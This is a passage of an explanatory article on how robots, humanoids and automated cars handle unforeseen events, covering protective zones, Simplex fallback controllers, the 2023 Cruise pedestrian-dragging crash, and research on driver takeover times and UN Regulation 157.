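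Another approach calculates every position that the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that such methods let a robot keep working when a person is only about 0.2 metres away. But they need continuous measurements of the person's pose, and a camera system may be least reliable when the person falls or is in an unusual posture.

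In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) kept the learned software out of the safety system. At two factories, a camera recorded where people walked over several shifts. A program replayed their routes against different sizes of protective zone and counted how often each would have stopped the robot. A larger zone usually allows the robot to move faster but causes more stops for people who are only passing by. In one workplace, the program recommended cutting the zone from 1.744 to 1.435 metres.

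Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two sites. The gain was modest and the trial was small, but a safety engineer had to approve each change, and the existing scanner still stopped the robot. An error in the camera's reading of a person would make the recommendation worse but would not make the safeguard less reliable. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any other companies, citing uncertainty about data protection as one obstacle. Even the two companies that took part were reluctant to change a safety set-up that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change means repeating the risk assessment.

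### Limiting the force of contact

Factories can also let the robot touch people, provided that it does not hit or squeeze them too hard. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a force limit becomes a speed limit. If the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness k, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, then

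*v_max = F_max / √(k × m), where m = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h)*

Suppose the force limit F_max is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the person. The combined mass m is then 8 kilograms, and the robot may move at up to 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's effective mass doubles, the speed limit falls to 0.48 metres per second.

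This protection works even when every sensor has missed the person, but someone has to decide in advance which part of the body the robot might hit. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and distinguishes between blows, where the body can recoil, and clamping, where it can't. A robot arm that moves slowly enough to touch a worker's hand safely may be too fast for her face, and if she bends down to pick something up, her face may be where her hand was. A force limit also gives little protection if the robot is holding a knife.

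### Humanoids and robots in homes

Humanoid robots make the distance harder to calculate, because they may fall if they simply stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studied one behind a light curtain, a row of beams that signals the robot to stop when someone crosses it. The basic formula is

*S = K × T + C*

where K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person or 2 for a reaching arm, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far someone can get through the beams before they register. Each extra 0.1 seconds of stopping time therefore adds 16 centimetres for a walking person.

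For a humanoid, T depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride when the signal arrives, so engineers have to use the longest time measured. That may not be the longest possible, especially if the robot is stepping over something that the tests did not include. The robot may also be walking toward the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The study handles this by restricting the robot's route and speed, and it does not claim that the complete robot meets a certified safety level.

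Homes have no light curtains, and they often include children and visitors with no training in working near a robot. *Robotics — Safety requirements* offers limited help here because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, the part addressed to robot manufacturers excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, advises designers to assume that people will make mistakes and use systems in unintended ways. It adds that the same error can matter more in a home. Water spilled by a robot makes a mess in a laboratory but could cause a fall in the home of someone who needs assistance.

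## Reaching a safe state without human help

A factory robot's protective stop is a *fallback*, which is what a machine does when it can't continue its task normally. Machines need some fallbacks that work without a person, because many events are over before anyone can respond. In October 2023, a pedestrian landed in front of a robotaxi in San Francisco 0.78 seconds before it hit her. In its analysis of the crash, released by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to hazards they expected, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night.

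### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design for such a fallback is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It lets a system keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment, and have recently applied it to software built with machine learning (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

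Simplex combines two controllers and a decision module that switches between them. The capable controller does the normal work and may be a neural network that nobody has proved safe. The simple controller does very little, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. Before each step, the decision module checks the capable controller's proposed action. If that action would put the machine in a state where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe, the simple controller takes over.

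*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't have to be able to do the machine's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that couldn't fly a mission but gets the aircraft away from the ground by rolling it and pulling up.

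*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. A car doing 65 miles per hour ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its state is not recoverable.

This approach suits unfamiliar events because the decision module doesn't need to classify them as unfamiliar. A horse, a sofa and a fallen tree all require the same response, provided that the sensors detect an obstacle.

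### Why the switch has to come early

If the simple controller only brakes in a straight line, the recoverable states are easy to calculate. A car at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which came to 70 metres at 65 miles per hour in the earlier freeway example. If it starts braking t seconds too late, it hits the obstacle at

*impact speed = √(2bvt)*

A delay of a tenth of a second leads to an impact at 13 miles per hour, half a second to one at 30, and a full second to one at 42. Because impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, even a very short delay adds a lot of speed.

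Switching at exactly 70 metres would also be too late. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the capable controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. Before the brakes respond, the car travels another 12 metres and speeds up slightly, so the switch has to happen about 83 metres from the obstacle.

The guarantee holds only if these assumptions are correct. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, a switch at 83 metres would end in a crash at about 38 miles per hour. Engineers can always assume a wet road, but then the simple controller will often interrupt safe driving.

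The decision module also depends on sensor data. If the perception software misses the obstacle, the module won't make the switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by applying the design to perception. Copies of a learned component tend to share its mistakes, so the backup should use a different kind of algorithm or sensor.

If the capable controller regains control as soon as the danger eases, it may cause the same danger again, making control switch back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum time under the simple controller, long enough for the machine to become stable.

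A collision check also would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes if the road immediately ahead was empty. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds checks on high-level commands, including whether a route enters a restricted region. Those checks might have helped, but only if someone had given the software data showing that the lanes were closed.

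### More than one way out

At high speed, a car can avoid an obstacle in less distance by changing lanes than by braking. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs about 1.7 seconds to move over one 3.5-metre lane. At 65 miles per hour, it travels 49 metres in that time, compared with 70 metres when braking to a stop. At 22 miles per hour, braking takes only 8 metres and changing lanes takes 17. So a car going 65 miles per hour may still be able to avoid an obstacle 60 metres ahead, but only if the next lane is free.

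*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) covers systems with several backup controllers. Engineers work out in advance where each backup is safe, and the machine assembles the safe region that applies to its current circumstances. This saves computing time during the event. Alternatively, the machine can calculate its possible futures while it operates. This method adapts better to new circumstances, but each calculation has to finish before the next decision is due.

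Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, which makes more sophisticated backups possible. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The safety proof holds only if the aircraft behave as the model predicts.

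Driverless taxis tend to rank their fallbacks by how much of the car still works. The usual goal is a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is normally a stop. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used five levels:

| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under tighter limits and returns to the depot |
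| 3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The more of the car that fails, the fewer places it can stop. But these levels describe faults inside the car, and an unfamiliar event outside may not cause a fault. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the October 2023 crash.

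### Working out a response during the event

All these fallbacks use manoeuvres or models that engineers prepared in advance. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to do without them. The method relies on the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on obstacle-free roads. It fits a curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps ahead. If the predicted errors exceed a threshold, the emergency response takes over for 30 steps.

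At each step, the software applies a combination of throttle, brake and steering and measures how fast the error changes. It uses the results to estimate which action will most slow or reverse the rise in error. It does some exploring in the early steps, then sticks with whatever worked best. The idea is that actions that make the scene more familiar also tend to make it safer.

In a driving simulator, Maguire and colleagues put nine stationary obstacles, including a vending machine and a motorcycle, in the path of a car that would otherwise have hit every one. At 20 kilometres per hour, the method avoided 71% of collisions, compared with 24% for random actions. At 30 kilometres per hour, with the response triggered by hand, the figures were 69% and 25%. The method did worse on curved roads, where the car needed to steer harder.

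The method finds useful actions, but random actions are a weak comparison. Alarms came about 8 metres from the obstacle on average. A real car at 20 kilometres per hour can stop in about 2.6 metres on a dry road once its brakes respond, so braking hard might well have worked better. Maguire and colleagues say they were not trying to build the best obstacle-avoidance system. Their approach is more interesting for machines with no obvious equivalent of braking, such as a drone that becomes hard to control near the ground and needs to climb.

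A more basic problem is that familiar scenes can be dangerous. Maguire and colleagues note that the error drops sharply when the car turns and the obstacle leaves the camera's view. This is fine if the car has steered around the obstacle, but the error would also drop if the obstacle were under the car.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) takes more account of what a scene means. Engineers or a language model first list general fallback strategies, which might include landing a drone on a flat roof. The robot looks for places where it could carry them out and keeps these ready in case its original route becomes unusable. It then plans a path that avoids both physical obstacles and places that are dangerous for other reasons. For example, a drone landing because of a faulty motor would also need to avoid a flat, empty roof that is on fire.

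Preparing destinations beforehand matters because large vision-language models can take seconds to answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* sensibly suggests having learned software propose actions and a Simplex-style check approve or reject them. The check can confirm that a drone will reach a roof without a collision, but not that the roof is a good destination.

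### Principles for events nobody predicted

In 2011, some motorists in Japan met a tsunami on the road, turned around and drove away, though most had presumably never practised this. Marron and colleagues start from this example and argue that designers can prepare a machine for such an event without knowing what it will be.

One suggestion is to program machines with broad rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers then define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway may reduce its speed, while a factory vehicle can stop at once. A machine can also have responsibilities beyond its immediate task. For example, a taxi that can't finish a trip should help its passenger find another way to travel.

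A machine can investigate, too. A factory vehicle that finds a large object in its way could nudge it to find out whether it is an empty box. A machine can also monitor the effects of its own actions. Marron and colleagues describe a robot in a 2015 competition that fell while stepping out of a vehicle that was still moving. If the robot had treated its own motion as a warning, it might have waited.

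Other principles concern the people and machines nearby. Some of the Japanese drivers probably never saw the wave and turned around because others did. Copying nearby drivers would also have worked for the Waymo on Interstate 280, since the human drivers beside it stayed behind the police. Marron and colleagues also recommend that machines announce their intentions, ask for help, and let strangers help even when the machine has not detected a problem. In some cases, a printed sticker with contact details would be enough.

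Marron and colleagues drew these principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and a workshop for students, and did not test them in an experiment. A rule such as "When sensing danger, get away" may only shift the difficulty to defining danger, since the rule is useful only if that definition covers the new event. The principles can also conflict. Copying drivers who are fleeing may mean speeding up when the rule for confusing situations is to slow down.

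### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a woman after it had already stopped, although the rule to slow down or stop when in doubt seems the safest of these. On the evening of 2 October 2023, the woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and paused in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

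| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel slips because her body resists the car's movement |
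| 5.8 | The difference in wheel rotation triggers a fallback |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact occurred. A frontal impact like this one should have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car would stay where it was. But the software's estimate of the woman's position was wrong, partly because the car's body hid her from its lidar at close range. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map prevented that position from being treated as an acceptable place to stop.

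The collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the problem was not a failure to classify the woman as a person. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The wheel slip then triggered a fallback meant for a malfunctioning car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The fallback limited her injuries although the software had not identified why the wheel was slipping.

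Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much to expect of the car before the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded braking the instant she landed in its lane, but concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman points out that the car had accelerated toward the crosswalk while she was in its lane, and had not treated the Nissan's collision a few feet away as a warning. His criticism seems fair, since companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust driverless cars.

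Sources disagree less about what happened next. Exponent says an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car requested remote guidance but moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for assistance after a collision, and not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

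A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that moving with someone under the car does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane until help arrives. Moving is then the worse choice if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.1%. The chance is surely higher than that when the car has just hit something that might be a pedestrian.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the recall of 950 driving systems and a software change that would have kept the car where it was. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so ordinary test driving would probably not have exposed the fault.

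### When a stop creates the hazard

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars so quick to pull over because of public criticism of earlier stops. In August 2023, a long line of its robotaxis stopped and clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach. City officials had also complained that robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. A car that stays put after every collision would add to these problems.

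The effects are worse when many cars stop together. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, caused at least 100 robotaxis to stop in the middle of the road. Power cuts, such as the one in San Francisco in December 2025, can also leave cars blocking traffic. Stopping may be reasonable for each car on its own, but together the stopped cars leave no room for an ambulance. Testing one car would not reveal this, so developers need to test what happens when the whole fleet uses the same fallback.

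Sudden stops can injure the people inside a car or cause a collision from behind. Contractors for Zoox told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shuts down and stops the car abruptly. Engadget cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road.

So a stop is better thought of as one option with its own risks. Koopman notes that the industry standard defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and other options may be safer. For example, a car stopped on a railway crossing is stable but could be hit by a train.

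### Avoiding the situation in advance

Companies can avoid some of these choices by restricting the operational design domain before anything goes wrong. Waymo kept its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood, and later suspended driverless freeway trips. Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from mishandling traffic breaks there, regardless of how their software would have responded.

For conditions that come and go, however, the system or its operator has to recognise the edge of the system's domain. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest that a system should notify people when it reaches that edge, and that developers should design it for a somewhat wider range of conditions than they expect. They acknowledge that the edge can be difficult to detect and that nobody has settled how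 to validate such a domain.

The system also has to recognize the problem early, for much the same reason that Simplex has to switch early. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour needs almost two minutes to reach a freeway exit two miles away. A weather forecast can easily give that much warning of heavy rain, but the Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke in Las Vegas had no such warning.

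## Handing control to a driver

A driverless taxi has to deal with an unfamiliar event alone, at least for the first few seconds. Most cars with automated driving still have someone in the driver's seat, and that person's duties depend on the car's level on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. In a *Level 2* car, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in whenever necessary. *Level 3*, or *conditional automation*, lets the driver read or watch a film until the car issues a *takeover request*, a signal to resume driving. A *Level 4* car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no driver within its operational design domain.

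### From the request to stable control

A takeover at Level 3 goes through six stages, some of which overlap.

| Stage | What happens | How an unfamiliar event can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The car registers that it will soon be unable to drive on | It may register this late or never |
| Request | The car sounds an alarm, shows a message or vibrates | The message may give no reason, or a wrong one |
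| Eyes and hands return | The driver puts down the phone, looks up and takes the wheel | Probably very little |
| Understanding | The driver works out what is happening and what to do | This takes longer if the event is strange to the driver too |
| Manoeuvre | The driver brakes or changes lane | The usual manoeuvre may be the wrong one |
| Stable control | The driver settles into normal driving | A rushed manoeuvre can make the car harder to steady |

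*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines *takeover time* as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate input. Experimenters usually count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10%. Measuring until the driver's hands reach the wheel would be less informative, since earlier studies found that this time barely varies between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is mostly reflex.

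The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment when the car would reach the hazard at its current speed. A driver who has just touched the brake has completed the takeover but has not yet avoided anything, so the budget also has to cover the manoeuvre:

*time budget ≥ takeover time + manoeuvre time*

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 27.8 metres a second. If it issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle, the obstacle is 194 metres away. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, stops the car in 64 metres, so the driver has 4.7 seconds to start braking. Braking more gently, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 129 metres and leaves 2.4 seconds. A driver who starts braking hard after six seconds will still hit the obstacle at about 75 kilometres per hour.

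### How long drivers take

Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 cites a meta-analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Takeovers in real cars look faster, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers. But many of those people were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, which a Level 3 driver does not have to do.

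Liang and colleagues found 23 factors that affect takeover time, which they divide into the demands of the task and the capability of the driver. Traffic is one of the clearer factors. In an experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, young drivers took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. In another experiment, drivers who were watching a video responded to a visual request in 2.42 seconds, or 1.88 seconds if it also included vibration. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study and about as fast in another.

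Drivers also take longer to take over when the time budget is longer. In a 2013 experiment, they took an average of 2.10 seconds with a budget of five seconds and 2.89 seconds with a budget of seven, so the extra two seconds gave them only 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

An average also doesn't show how long slower drivers take. Takeover times for Körber's young drivers in dense traffic had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average took 4.69 seconds, almost exactly the deadline for hard braking in the example above. If takeover times followed a bell curve, about one driver in six would be slower still and could not avoid the obstacle by braking alone. Real takeover times have a longer tail of slow responses than a bell curve.

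Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these budgets leave an average of six seconds after the driver's first input, which they call the *takeover buffer*. They also propose that longer budgets improve outcomes up to a point, after which outcomes slowly get worse because a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm. This is still a hypothesis, and the size of the decline will depend partly on what researchers measure. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, based on their own experience of the takeover.

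### Nine takeovers in a simulator

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for a time budget that would suit different drivers and situations. In their experiment, 57 people rode in a simulated car at 100 kilometres per hour on a two-lane motorway. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each automated drive, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A collision lay seven seconds ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to pass it.

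Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. In this *n-back task*, a blue box moves around a screen, and the person presses a button when the box returns to where it was *n* steps earlier. A larger *n* places more demand on memory.

Nobody crashed in these 513 takeovers. By the rule of three, the crash rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because the same people drove repeatedly. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply, come closer to the hazard and feel more at risk. The memory task had less effect. It made drivers less satisfied and brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

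Drivers did best when they had a takeover buffer of five or six seconds, but the experiment does not show that the buffer caused this. The time budget was always seven seconds, so drivers with a six-second buffer were those who had responded in one second, and fast responders may also be better at the manoeuvre. A proper test would give similar drivers different time budgets.

Most participants wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferred budget was roughly

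*preferred budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time*

in seconds, which gives 7.9 seconds for a takeover time of two seconds and 10.4 for five. Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a simpler rule. The car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, and 5.30 otherwise. The rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But its two constants came from the same preferences, and nobody drove with the adaptive budgets. It also has an odd jump, since a driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less than one with 3.0.

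The participants could expect these events and were unsure only of the exact moment. They had received an explanation of the system and practised for ten minutes, then encountered the same kind of obstacle nine times, with a request each time. Some of the experiments behind the 2.72-second average were even more artificial, because participants were told to react to a signal as quickly as possible. A driver who has spent an hour absorbed in a film and looks up at something strange would therefore probably take longer than the published times.

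The car can also adapt the time budget only when it can choose when to ask the driver to take over. It can do that before roadworks that are on its map, but not when a load falls from a truck, because the event then determines how much time is available. Liang and colleagues accept this and intend their rule for situations that are not time-critical.

### Surprise as a change of belief

When an alarm sounds, researchers can time a driver's reaction from that moment. Ordinary traffic often provides no such starting point, because a driver only gradually realises that something is wrong. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper from Waymo, treats surprise as a mismatch between what someone believed and what then happened. It uses a learned model to predict a probability distribution for each road user's future position, and compares four measures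 of the mismatch.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 90% chance that the car ahead will continue, a 9% chance that it will slow gently and a 1% chance that it will stop hard. As the car begins a hard stop, the driver's beliefs shift to 10%, 20% and 70%. In another case, a car ahead has its turn signal on, and the driver thinks it equally likely that the car will change lanes or that someone forgot to cancel the signal. When the car begins to move over, the driver becomes 95% sure of a lane change.

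In the table, P is the earlier probability, Q is the later one, x is the outcome, and the logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | Hard stop | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | −log P(x) | 4.6 | 0.69 |
| Residual information | log(highest P / P(x)) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Bayesian surprise | Sum over outcomes of Q × log(Q / P) | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Antithesis | The same sum, but only over outcomes that were unlikely before and are more likely now | 3.1 | 0 |

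Surprisal is above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs. For a continuous quantity such as position, it also depends on how finely the researchers divide the road, since halving each division adds 0.69 to the score. *Residual information* avoids both problems by comparing the outcome with the most likely one.

The other two measures compare beliefs about the future, so they can rise before the other car has moved far. Bayesian surprise registers any change in belief, including a gain in certainty. *Antithesis* excludes outcomes that were already within expectations, meaning those whose log-probability was at least average under the earlier belief.

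Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was, as they intended. But two chosen examples are weak evidence, and the model's predictions may differ from what the drivers in the recordings expected.

These measures can be used to explain when people respond. Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a driver's response builds up as surprising evidence accumulates. In its simplest form, the driver responds at the first moment t when

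*s_1 × Δt + s_2 × Δt + ... + s_t × Δt ≥ θ*

where s is the surprise at each time step, Δt is the length of a step and θ is a threshold. If the threshold is 1, surprise arriving at 2 units a second produces a response after half a second, while surprise at 0.5 units a second takes two seconds. A conflict that escalates quickly therefore gets a faster response, which a fixed reaction time cannot reproduce.

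In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the simulated driver makes a new plan when accumulated surprise reaches the threshold, instead of braking automatically, so it can also steer. The model adds no random noise as the surprise accumulates. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models, cites a car-following simulation that reproduced real drivers' intermittent speed adjustments by accumulating evidence.

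### Why reliable automation can slow a driver down

A driver who trusts the automation may need more evidence before acting. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle and has not braked, and each further tenth of a second without braking is twice as likely if the automation has missed the obstacle as if it is about to respond. A driver who starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10 chance that the automation has missed the obstacle will think it more likely than not after 0.4 seconds. A driver who starts at 1 in 1,000 will take a full second. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The numbers are invented, but a low starting estimate is reasonable when the automation has a good safety record.

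The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be difficult. The designer may have wanted to replace the operator as unreliable, but the operator then has to check a machine that normally does the job better. Manual skills fade without practice, and even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Systems that rarely need human intervention may therefore require the most operator training.

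A supervising driver loses some *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A glance can quickly restore the driver's perception of what is nearby, but it takes longer to work out that the car behind has been closing in for ten seconds or that the next lane is about to end. *Complacency* is a separate problem in which a driver checks less often because earlier checks found nothing. One person in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off.

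*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared supervised automation with manual driving in a simulator. Most drivers acted in advance of hazards when driving manually, but with the automation on, they began to brake or steer later and came closer to a collision. There was weaker evidence that they also looked at the hazards later, which suggests that drivers can see a hazard without promptly deciding to act on it.

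### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a more dramatic version of this on a test track. Across three experiments, researchers at Volvo Cars had 106 people supervise highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

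Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act, which fits the idea that drivers wait for evidence that the automation has failed. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers would not let them hit anything, so the share of drivers who crash could be lower on a public road. But these drivers had supervised the car for only half an hour, and an owner who has driven for months without a problem has more reason to trust it. Expectations can also affect braking in ordinary driving. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found that unmet expectations about distractions slowed braking in a virtual driving task but made lane-keeping more precise.

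### When no request comes

Most takeover experiments study *announced failures*, in which the car detects that it needs help and alerts the driver. In a *silent failure*, the car does not detect the problem and keeps driving. In the Tempe crash, for example, the Uber operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Suppose the automation encounters an event that it cannot handle. If q is the probability that it issues a request in time, a is the driver's chance of success after a request, and s is the chance of success without one, then

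*chance of a good outcome = q × a + (1 − q) × s*

With q at 90%, a at 98% and s at 70%, 4.8% of these events end badly. Silent failures make up a tenth of the events but account for about 63% of the bad outcomes. If the driver is reading and s falls to zero, bad outcomes rise to 11.8% of events, and silent failures account for 85% of them. In this invented case, a perfect takeover request would prevent only a small part of the harm.

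q is likely to be low for unfamiliar events, since a detector may miss them for the same reason that the driving software mishandles them. A system can also fail silently after detecting a hazard. On the flooded road in San Antonio, the car detected the water but misjudged its ability to continue.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers *automated lane keeping systems* at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres per hour.

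For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue the request early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the event. It keeps driving while it waits for a response and has to make the request more insistent within four seconds.

If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. Unless the car has a severe fault, it waits at least ten seconds after the request began before doing this. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, to a stop in the safest place it can reach. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that braking rate. It therefore must issue a request at least 524 metres before a planned event.

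The car also has to check that the driver can respond. It issues a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also give a warning unless at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, have each shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car issues a request. If someone loses consciousness at 130 kilometres per hour, the car could travel for 64 seconds and 2.1 kilometres under these limits before it stops.

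Regulation 157 requires an activated system to manage all situations, including during a takeover request, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. In the Delft simulator, by contrast, the human driver had to avoid the obstacle within seven seconds. Results from such experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a car that meets the regulation would crash.

The regulation relies instead on detection. It requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to return control, but manufacturers can only list and test the kinds of situation they have thought of. Its definition of an unplanned event is similarly limited to events that are unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening", such as roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles and a load falling from a truck. In the terms used earlier, these events are at most atypical.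 A separate rule requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in conditions the regulation does not specify. This standard is sensible, but no test could cover every such condition.

### Designs that help drivers take over

Giving a takeover request in two stages, with an early warning to get ready and a later one to act, can make it easier to handle. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers preferred seven seconds between the two warnings, while a nine-second gap led them to pay more attention to their other task. With a seven-second gap and another seven seconds to take over, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour would have to give the first warning 389 metres before the hazard. That is feasible for roadworks on a map but not for most unexpected hazards.

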